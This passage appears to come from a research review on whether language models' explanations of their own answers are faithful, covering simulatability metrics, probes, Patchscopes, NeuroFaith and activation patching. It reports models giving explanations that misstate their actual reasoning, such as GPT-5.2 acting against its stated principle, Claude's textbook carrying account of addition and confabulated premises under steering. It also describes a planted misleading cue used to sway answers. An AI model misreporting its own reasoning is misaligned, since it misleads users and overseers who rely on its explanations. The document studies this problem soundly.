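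The score also depends on the simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, the score for the same human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but the gains on individual examples correlated only weakly (0.29). Of the 85 explanations that turned T5's prediction from right to wrong, 56 made no difference to the human simulator.

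Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations showed no clear relation to LAS. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, even though the workers were told to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020) had already found, across several other explanation methods, that people's ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped.

Hase and colleagues then trained joint models to raise LAS directly. They rewarded explanations that helped a simulator predict the model's answer when it also had the input, and penalized explanations that revealed the answer without the input. With the more stable of their two training methods, leakage on CoS-E fell from 85.58% to 75.21% for the label-explaining model, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

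### Testing the metrics themselves

In *FRAME*, Chan and colleagues asked whether scores of this kind measure how well an explanation fits its label. They replaced the explanation with the label itself, since nothing could fit the label better, and set three requirements for a good metric. It should give this replacement the highest score. The score should stay the same when only the wording changes, but change when the meaning does. The score should also not depend on how accurate the model under study is.

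None of the existing metrics met all three. With a pretrained T5 simulator that learned to predict the model's e-SNLI outputs, revealing the label raised accuracy by only 9.1 points. The gain also differed by 33 points between examples that the model had labelled correctly and incorrectly. Chan and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because a simulator that has already learned the language and the task can often predict the output without help. With their proposed simulator, which starts from random weights, the gain was 54.8 points, and the difference between correct and incorrect examples fell below 2 points. To put people in a similar position, they shifted each letter of the text one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", and had five annotators learn the task from patterns alone.

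The larger gain is less impressive than it looks, because a weak simulator has more room to improve. A simulator that already predicts nine in ten outputs from the input alone can gain only about ten percentage points, however good the explanation. A weak simulator is also poorly suited to evaluating real explanations, whose value depends on what the words mean. Pretrained simulators that had been trained on the correct labels were the most sensitive to meaning overall.

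The two approaches conflict more deeply over the bare label, which *FRAME* treats as the ideal explanation and LAS is designed to discount. Chan and colleagues concede that the label reveals very little about a model's reasoning. They also point out that the simulator must be a different model, since a copy of the original would predict every output without any explanation, and that researchers must then assume the simulator reasons similarly to the original. They recommend moving beyond such metrics.

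### Predicting the answer to a related input

Leakage is a problem because the observer predicts the same answer that the explanation is about. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead has the observer predict the model's answer to a different but similar input. The observer knows the original answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that merely repeats it gives the observer no new information.

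Researchers tested 18 chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no judgements and choices between two options. Six of the seven datasets are tables of people's characteristics, which they turned into short descriptions. In one task, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The related input is another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age. Using existing records avoids the odd sentences that random word insertion can produce. Five language models served as observers on 7,000 pairs of inputs, and four of them were also among the 18 tested.

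Because an observer that already predicts well has less room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (acc with explanation − acc without explanation) / (1 − acc without explanation)

For GPT-5.2, the observers' average accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. The gain of 9.55 points is 34.7% of the 27.50 points available. A normalized gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made prediction worse. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%:

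| Family | Models, in order of size | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

The smallest models gave the least informative explanations. Above about 4 billion parameters, size made little consistent difference outside the Qwen family. Letting a model reason longer before answering also made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users helped observers more than the private reasoning, which was about five times as long.

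Some results were much worse than these averages. The normalized gain was 42.8% on diabetes diagnosis but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made prediction markedly worse (−30.4%). GPT-5.2's appeal to a principle of not taking active measures comes from one of these dilemmas, in which going straight ahead would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, contrary to its stated principle.

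The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. For the ten models they report, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The label is somewhat too strong, since the observers might also have been wrong without the explanation. Randomness in the models' answers can't account for most of the failures. For Gemma 3 27B, an observer that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 91.0%, compared with 34.9% with the model's explanations.

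The models gave the answer and the explanation in random order, so the results average over both orders. The gain for explanations written after the answer could be higher or lower than this average.

### Self-generated explanations against verbalized attributions

Hong and Roth used a similar test to compare a model's own explanations with explanations built from attribution scores. Three chat models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The attribution method MExGen changed parts of the passage to find the sentence and the word that most influenced the first answer. A template then turned the result into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation.

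The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation, after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
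| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

This is discouraging for label-first explanations, since quoting one sentence of the passage was at least three times as useful. But the comparison is flawed because the published prompts for GPT-5-mini contain both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives GPT-5-mini information it needs to answer the second question, whether or not it reveals anything about the model.

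Step-by-step reasoning can help in the same way. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890, but after reading the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

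A control with random sentences only partly answers this objection. For Llama, a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points and the most influential one added 16.9, so the choice of sentence mattered. But the sentence that best supports one answer may also be more informative about neighbouring questions than a random one. The advantage also depended on the observer, and the quoted sentence added only 3.9 points when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions.

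Hong and Roth also trained a small student model to imitate each chat model, with or without that model's explanations as extra training material. At test time the student had the passage but no explanation. Quoted sentences now made almost no difference (between −1.0 and 0.2 points). This may be because their earlier value came from supplying the passage, or because they are poor training material.

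### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible argument for an answer might help an observer, whoever wrote it. The results of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* give a reason to suspect this. Without an explanation, the observers too often expected the answer to change. When the answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. An argument for the original answer may simply make that answer look more stable. Observers less prone to this error also gained less from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash gained 4.8 points and Qwen 3 32B gained 11.9.

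The researchers therefore swapped each explanation for one by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the three strongest models in each family, or both Gemini models:

| Family | Own explanation (%) | Borrowed explanation (%) | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
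| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict it more than borrowed explanations did, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. But borrowed explanations still gave 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model. Hong and Roth found much the same when they swapped step-by-step reasoning between models. Llama's own reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, compared with 22.8 for Qwen's reasoning and 19.0 for Mistral's.

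*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the remaining advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. Part of the advantage could come from a model's private reasoning, which it can reread when it explains. But private reasoning can't account for all of it, because the Gemma models have none, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept an advantage with theirs switched off.

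However, the advantage doesn't require access to the computation behind a particular answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that an employee will soon leave. GPT-5.2 stresses her short tenure, while Claude cites her low salary, junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and a longer tenure, all five observers predict GPT-5.2's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Claude's. GPT-5.2 may have drawn on the states that produced its first answer. Or it may have reconstructed a reason: it processed the employee's details again and picked out short tenure because it generally treats tenure as important, in both answers and explanations. A reconstructed explanation would help observers just as much.

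The researchers also conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their control doesn't test this, because the borrowed explanations came from models explaining their own answers, and two models that agree on one question may disagree on the next. A fairer comparison would use explanations from a model trained on many of GPT-5.2's past judgements, as more direct experiments on privileged access require. If those explanations also showed observers that tenure matters most in GPT-5.2's judgements, GPT-5.2's own explanations would be no evidence that it can inspect its hidden states.

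## Reading hidden states before and during the explanation

Insertion tests and simulatability use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can look for more direct evidence by reading the model's hidden states. If the reason a model gives also appears in the hidden states that produce its answer, that favours the shared computation account.

Reading hidden states gives limited evidence, because a model can hold information without using it. For example, a sentence in the prompt is easy to detect in the early layers just because its words are in the input. Eftekharizadeh summarizes the distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". All the models in this section are prompted large language models.

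### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. A common form is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. Researchers run the model on many examples and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They fit w and b on some of the examples and test the probe on the rest. A simpler version uses the average state for "yes" examples minus the average for "no" examples as w.

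*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses probes to find when Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B choose an answer to a four-option science question. The models were prompted to give the answer letter straight away, as in label-first order. A probe could identify the option the model would choose at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer".

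They then shuffled the letters A to D among the options without retraining the probes. At the line break, the probes could still identify the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. In the late layers just before the answer, they could identify the new letter but not the position. The models apparently choose an option and then look up its letter.

Even a very accurate probe may reveal little about what drives the output. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect incorrect step-by-step solutions to maths problems. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning it gave a random incorrect solution a higher error score than a random correct one 95% of the time. Yet removing the probe's direction from the hidden states changed accuracy by only a few points, and mixing in states from correct solutions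 could make the output incoherent.

They conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". This goes somewhat too far, since an intervention that wrecks the output can't show what the signal normally does. But the probe clearly wasn't useful for correcting the model, despite its accuracy.

The timing of the probe also matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a probe applied after a model has written out its reasoning may simply recover that text.

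### Putting a hidden state into words

A probe can only choose among the categories it was trained on. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, avoid this limit by having a language model describe the hidden state:

1. Run the model on the original text and save the hidden state at one token and layer.
2. Run the same model, or another one, on a new prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
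3. At a chosen layer, replace the hidden state of the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue and read what it writes.

The new prompt does not contain the original text, so anything the model writes about that text must depend on the saved state. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions change across layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander the Great. The method needs no labelled examples. It did better than probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and about as well on five others.

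Its weakness is that the model keeps computing after the replacement. If the saved state represents only the film *Persona*, the model may recall the film's director while it writes the description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the output may include information that the state did not contain.

### NeuroFaith: looking for the reasons a model gives

Bhan and colleagues use these tools in NeuroFaith to compare explanations with the states behind the answer. They tested Gemma 2 models of three sizes and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each model answers first and then receives the request "Give me a simple explanation of your answer." The method has three steps:

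1. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons.
2. An interpretability method checks for each concept in the hidden states from the run that produced the answer.
3. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts that pass this check.

In one example, the model must complete the sentence "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is". This takes two steps, from *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. If the explanation names Bergman, the researchers use Patchscopes to check for him in the hidden states at the last token of "Persona". They search seven fairly early layers in the Gemma models, because previous work found that models identify the intermediate entity there. They generate two descriptions of each state and count Bergman as found if any description mentions him.

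Each explanation of this kind names one intermediate entity, so its score is either 0 or 1. If the explanation names the wrong director, the researchers look for that person instead, so an explanation can be faithful but factually wrong.

They scored 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect answers. The first two columns of results below cover correct answers only, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct entity decodable | Explanation names correct entity | Faithful, correct answers | Faithful, incorrect answers |
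|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.3 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 74.0 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64.9 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9 | 70.2 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

Even when the models answered correctly, the correct intermediate entity was decodable in only 48% to 65% of cases. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes take a shortcut, such as associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. Among the Gemma models, explanations of correct answers were more faithful in larger models. Explanations of correct answers were also more faithful than those of incorrect answers, except in the smallest model.

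In 15% to 20% of correct answers, the explanation named the correct entity but Patchscopes did not find it in the hidden states. Bhan and colleagues call this "explainer parrot". The reconstruction account predicts it, since a model could answer without using Bergman and then name him in the explanation because he is the obvious link.

The opposite mismatch was rarer, at 3% to 6% of correct answers. In one case, the model correctly named William Chomsky as the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse. Its explanation gave her husband as Morris Halle, but Patchscopes found Noam Chomsky, her actual husband, in the hidden states behind the answer. This explanation would have passed an insertion test that added the word "spouse", because it mentions that word.

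The results were much worse on Socrates, a harder set of two-step questions, where Gemma 2 27B answered only 3.4% correctly. Its explanations of those correct answers named the right entity in 72.8% of cases, but Patchscopes found that entity in 36.4%. Faithfulness was 27.3% for correct answers and 7.6% for incorrect ones. Either the model reconstructed most of these explanations, or Patchscopes often missed entities that the model had used.

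### Whether a failed search shows absence

A concept may be present even if NeuroFaith fails to find it, because NeuroFaith searches only a few layers at one token, and information moves around inside a model. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, the position of the winning option was easy to decode at one token in the middle layers but not at the tokens just before the answer, so a search of only those later tokens would have missed it. Bhan and colleagues found that searching a single state instead of the full set changed faithfulness by only about 10%, but this comparison doesn't cover the positions they left out.

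Patchscopes can also miss facts that the model gets right when asked directly. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested it on six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or the sport an athlete plays. With Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes recovered the right answer 38% of the time on average, while the same model got 64% right when given the original text and the question. For currencies, the figures were 31% and 82%. Some of the gap may be because the model retrieves a fact at a later layer or token than the one inspected. Even in those cases, an entity missing from the description could still have contributed to the answer.

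Successful searches are uncertain too. Li and colleagues found that descriptions of hidden states often reflect knowledge stored in the describing model instead of the original model. Using one model in both roles removes this difference, but the model might still retrieve a fact only while describing the state. For example, Patchscopes might decode "Bergman" from the hidden state at "Persona" even if the model never retrieved his name when answering.

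One way to check would be to ask about the nationality of the film's lead actress instead. If Bergman still appeared in the hidden states, that would reflect a general association with *Persona* rather than show how the model worked out the director's country. NeuroFaith's 68.8% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the explanation names an entity that the model used.

Researchers can get stronger evidence that a model uses an intermediate entity by changing the model's representation of it and checking whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

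### Erasing concepts from a classifier's states

For classification, NeuroFaith also intervenes. Bhan and colleagues used AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, and Ledgar, a set of contract clauses to sort by type. For each concept on a fixed list, such as "teams" or "financial markets", they computed a direction:

c = average state with the concept − average state without it

They then subtracted this direction from the hidden state at the last token of the input, in the layers where the concept was detectable. They raised the strength λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and fitted a line to the probability of the model's chosen label:

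h ← h − λc

p(label) = β₀ + β₁λ

Suppose that erasing "teams" steadily lowers the probability of "sport" from 0.95 to 0.70. Then β₁ is −0.25, and an explanation that mentions the teams includes something that affected the label. Bhan and colleagues treat β₁ as zero if a significance test gives p > 0.01.

The published formula counts a concept as important if β₁ is positive. This is presumably a sign error, because erasing a concept that supported the label should lower the label's probability. A tiny but steady effect can pass the significance test, because the test depends on how well the eleven points fit a line.

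The table shows faithfulness for correctly labelled texts, with label accuracy in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AGNews | Ledgar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6 (86.5) | 58.9 (40.3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0 (88.7) | 56.0 (59.7) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0 (88.9) | 53.0 (58.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6 (80.6) | 94.8 (82.9) |

Larger models did not consistently give more faithful explanations. On AGNews, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 22 points higher than the 27-billion-parameter version, and on Ledgar faithfulness fell slightly as model size increased. Bhan and colleagues suggest that faithfulness may be correlated with task accuracy. The evidence is weak, since the two larger Gemma models were almost equally accurate on AGNews, and Mistral was the least accurate there but had the second-highest faithfulness.

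They also treat it as a sign of reliability that the method flags explanations citing "companies" as a reason for the label "world". But the model may have actually used that odd reason, so this example is evidence that the method matches human ideas of plausibility, not that it measures faithfulness.

### Detecting and repairing unfaithful explanations

Computing these scores takes many steps, so Bhan and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect unfaithful explanations directly. They gave each model the question with the model's own answer and explanation, and saved the hidden states at the last token. They then trained a probe at each layer to separate explanations NeuroFaith had scored as fully faithful from those scored as fully unfaithful, and combined the probes' predictions by vote.

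The probes' F1 scores ranged from 61.1% to 74.5% across models and tasks. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. These scores are modest. A detector that put every explanation in the target class would score 67% on balanced data, unless the researchers averaged F1 over both classes.

The probe uses hidden states recorded after the model finishes the explanation, so the concern in *Why2Speak* applies. The probe may detect signs in the text, such as an unlikely director, without detecting a mismatch between the explanation and the states that led to the answer. It was also trained on NeuroFaith's scores, so it inherits their errors.

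A probe that detects a general signal of faithfulness should also work on tasks it was not trained on. For Gemma 2 27B, a probe trained on AGNews reached 63.1% on Ledgar, and one trained on two-step questions reached 61.3% on AGNews. But the probe trained on two-step questions reached only 36.1% on Ledgar, and transfer was generally weaker in the smaller models.

The researchers then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states as it ran. On two-step questions, this made 8.7% to 11.1% of the unfaithful explanations faithful by NeuroFaith's measure. Subtracting a direction that other researchers had linked to hallucination worked almost as well (8.5% to 10.0%), while subtracting one linked to deception made about 4% faithful. The similar results for the faithfulness and hallucination directions suggest that much of the improvement came from making explanations more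 accurate in general.

A breakdown of the repairs supports this. Steering repaired 40% to 58% of the explanations that named the wrong entity when the correct one was decodable, as in the Chomsky example. It repaired only 1% to 2% of the "explainer parrot" cases, where the explanation was already factually correct. Naming the correct entity is enough to repair an explanation of the first kind, whether the model retrieves the name from the states behind its answer or works it out again.

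### When the answer is settled

When a model explains before it answers, its hidden states may already favour one answer before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests this on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model receives a two-option question and an instruction to think step by step. A probe at the last token of the prompt then predicts the answer the model will give after its reasoning. The probe's performance is measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

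| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of these questions right without reasoning and 89.6% with it. This suggests that the models often work out the answer as they write when a task requires it.

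A model can still change an answer that a probe can predict. When the researchers replaced the written reasoning with dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on the anachronisms task. The probes had predicted the original answers on that task almost perfectly, so the models had initially leaned strongly toward them.

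The researchers then added the probe's direction to the hidden states of every token the model generated, to push it towards the wrong answer. This changed answers more often than random directions of the same length did. They used GPT-5-mini to sort the resulting false justifications into three kinds:

- In *confabulation*, the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. In one example, steering made a model accept an implausible sentence about Lionel Messi, and its reasoning included the claim that he is a basketball player.
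- In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the answer does not follow from them.
- In *hallucination*, at least one premise is false and the answer does not follow from the premises either. This became more common as steering grew stronger.

In the confabulations, the reasoning changed to fit the new answer, so steering along the direction did more than swap one answer word for another. However, the steering also acted on the final answer's tokens and may have changed some answers directly, which would explain the non-entailment cases. In a test on one reasoning model (a model trained to deliberate at length), probes predicted answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them.

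In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models by observing their outputs. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, which showed when its answer last changed. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

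These averages combine very different results across tasks. With brief reversals ignored, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 77% of maths problems, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of tasks that required choosing a software tool. The title therefore fits tool choice much better than maths. After its last change, the model may still be checking its answer, and the check could have led to another change, so not everything after that point explains a settled decision.

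Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to detect when the current answer matched the final one. Stopping the reasoning when the probe detected a match saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. The hidden states evidently contain some information about whether further reasoning will change the answer.

The timing figures do not apply to label-first models. The steering results are more relevant, because a label-first model always explains an answer already decided. The confabulations show that models can invent facts to support such an answer, but not how often they do so without steering.

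The probes also detect the answer but not the reason for it. A state that represents "implausible" could help a model write a consistent explanation, but under the shared computation account, the explanation must draw on whatever made the sentence seem implausible.

### An addition problem

In one label-first example, an explanation can be compared directly with the computation behind the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They traced the computation by breaking the model's internal activity into interpretable features and following how these influenced one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other combined the final digits, 6 and 9, to establish that it ends in 5. Together, they gave 95.

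When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The arithmetic is correct, and the explanation partly matches the trace, since the model did combine the final digits. But the trace contained no carrying step, and the explanation left out the rough estimate.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training, where the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written but has to develop its own internal method for adding numbers. This fits the reconstruction account well, because the model could produce the same textbook explanation for any sum without using the states that produced the answer.

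This is only one case, and arithmetic may be unusually prone to such a mismatch because people have a standard way of explaining it that differs from what the model does. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. The researchers traced how the model produced "95", but not how it produced the explanation. The mismatch therefore shows that the explanation was inaccurate, but not whether the model used any of the states behind its answer when writing the explanation.

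## Changing hidden states: does the explanation use what produced the answer?

Researchers test whether a model's explanation draws on the same hidden states as its answer by changing hidden states and measuring what happens to the explanation. Tracing how the model produced the answer does not show this. Nearly all the experiments below used prompted language models that answer first and explain afterwards. The last used a model fine-tuned to describe its own behaviour.

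### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In an invented example, the premise is "A man holds a red umbrella" and the hypothesis is "The umbrella is red", so the label is "entailment". Changing "red" to "blue" in the premise makes the label "contradiction". A researcher then runs the model three times:

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the original text, and the researcher saves its hidden states. Suppose it gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90.
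2. In the *corrupted run*, it processes the edited text, and the probability falls to 0.10.
3. In the *patched run*, it processes the edited text again, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with the saved state for the same token and layer. If that state is the one for the premise's colour word in a middle layer, the probability might rise to 0.82.

The edit as a whole lowered the probability by 0.80, and restoring a single state recovered 0.72 of that. The recovered amount is the state's indirect effect:

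indirect effect = p(patched) − p(corrupted)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a table of indirect effects. In a decoder-only model the table starts at the edited word, because the states before it are the same in both runs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls copying states from the clean run into the corrupted run "denoising", and the reverse "noising". Denoising shows which states restore the original behaviour, and noising shows which ones break it. The results can differ when the label depends on more than one state. If it needs two states together, restoring one may not bring the label back, although corrupting either would change it. If either state is enough, restoring one brings the label back, but corrupting only one has no effect.

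### Causal Faithfulness: one table for the answer, one for the explanation

Yeo and colleagues built a faithfulness score on denoising, which they call Causal Faithfulness. They make one table of indirect effects on the answer, Cₐ, and another of indirect effects on the explanation, Cₑ. When an output has several tokens, each entry is an average over them. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

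CaF = Σ Cₐ(i, ℓ) · Cₑ(i, ℓ) / (‖Cₐ‖ · ‖Cₑ‖)

The sum runs over all tokens i and layers ℓ. CC-SHAP has the same form, but it compares the contributions of input words and does not sum over layers.

The table continues the umbrella example with invented effects for two possible explanations:

| Hidden state | Answer | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour word in premise, middle layer | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
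| Colour word in premise, late layer | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| "red" in hypothesis, middle layer | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| "red" in hypothesis, late layer | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| **Similarity to the answer** | | **0.99** | **0.22** |
| **Similarity after adding up the layers** | | **1.00** | **0.91** |

Explanation A depends on the same states as the answer and scores 0.99, even though the effects on it are much smaller than those on the answer, because cosine similarity ignores overall size. Explanation B depends on the same two words but mostly in other layers, and it scores 0.22. If the researcher adds up each word's effects across layers, the difference between layers disappears and B scores 0.91. Yeo and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models, where scores that ignored layers were at least as high as the full scores in all 18 comparisons.

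The researchers tested the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using 100 examples per task and averaging over three runs. The base models had three worked examples in the prompt, and the chat models had none. For CoS-E and e-SNLI, the researchers edited the words that people had marked as important so that a different answer became correct. For ComVE, they replaced a statement that defies common sense with one that doesn't. Each replacement needed the same number of tokens as the original so that token positions matched between the original and edited inputs.

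These are the scores, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Size | CaF, base | CaF, chat | CC-SHAP, base | CC-SHAP, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 2B | 13 | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| CoS-E | 9B | 18 | 39 | 35 | 89 |
| CoS-E | 27B | 34 | 37 | 40 | 15 |
| e-SNLI | 2B | 8 | 11 | 65 | 64 |
| e-SNLI | 9B | 26 | 41 | 37 | 91 |
| e-SNLI | 27B | 34 | 39 | 62 | 54 |
| ComVE | 2B | −6 | 44 | 82 | 98 |
| ComVE | 9B | 24 | 40 | 47 | 91 |
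| ComVE | 27B | 39 | 51 | 82 | 76 |

On Causal Faithfulness, the chat version scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons. Yeo and colleagues suggest that base models may not understand what a request to explain a decision involves. Chat models were also usually more accurate, but that can't be the whole reason, because the two 27-billion-parameter versions were almost equally accurate on e-SNLI (91% and 90%) and the chat version still scored 5 points higher. The difference in prompts could also have contributed.

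The CC-SHAP results differ. On every task, chat training sharply raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score and lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's. On CoS-E, the two larger chat models are almost tied on Causal Faithfulness but far apart on CC-SHAP. These CC-SHAP scores are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They range from 15 to 98, while Parcalabescu and Frank's averages for explanations written after the answer, which came from other models, never exceeded 26 on the same scale.

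Yeo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the unnatural masked inputs that CC-SHAP relies on. They may be right, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which score is better. Zaman and Srivastava's known-reason benchmark could help settle this, but it doesn't cover Causal Faithfulness.

Causal Faithfulness scores also rose with plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, particularly on ComVE. Yeo and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small. If the correlation is real, better models may give explanations that are both more faithful and more plausible, or the score may partly reflect how closely an explanation resembles one a person would write.

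### Why matching locations need not mean matching content

Like CC-SHAP, Causal Faithfulness compares where the answer and the explanation get their information, not what that information is. A patch replaces a whole hidden state, and the state for "red" in the premise might represent both the colour and the word itself. The answer could depend on whether the two colours match, while the explanation might only need the word to repeat it. Patching that state would then produce a large effect in the same cell of the table for both.

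The method itself also produces some agreement. In the first layers, the two runs differ only at the edited words, so restoring those states will affect any output that depends on the edit. On CoS-E, the edited words often had a larger effect than the answer choice the model picked, especially on the explanation. A useful baseline would compare the answer's table from one model with the explanation's table from another. The base and chat versions of the same Gemma model would suit this, since they have the same number of layers. If the similarity were still around 0.4, that score would be little evidence that an explanation draws on the computation behind its own model's answer.

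The method also restores only one state at a time, which can miss interactions between components. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) proved in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that when one component feeds into another through a simple linear connection, patching one at a time cannot detect some of the interactions between them. Among interactions that can be written as polynomials of degree three or less, the undetectable share is 30.0% of the dimensions with two components and 71.4% with five.

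In 185 runs of GPT-2 and two Qwen models, no such interaction was completely invisible. But in 171 of them, patching both components together made the interaction that the connection predicted over ten times more visible, in mean square. The problem is not always serious. In one well-studied GPT-2 circuit, changing an earlier component altered a later component's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. For Causal Faithfulness, the risk is that a model combines two states one way to answer and another way to explain, while the two tables look much the same.

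### A cue with a known effect on the answer

Eftekharizadeh avoided part of this problem by adding one cause of the answer to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentioned that cause. The prompts used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A cue before each question named a wrong option: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)."

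To measure its effect, Eftekharizadeh ran each question with and without the cue. Without it, the three main models chose that wrong option about 22% of the time. The table shows how much the cue raised this figure and how many explanations attributed the answer to it:

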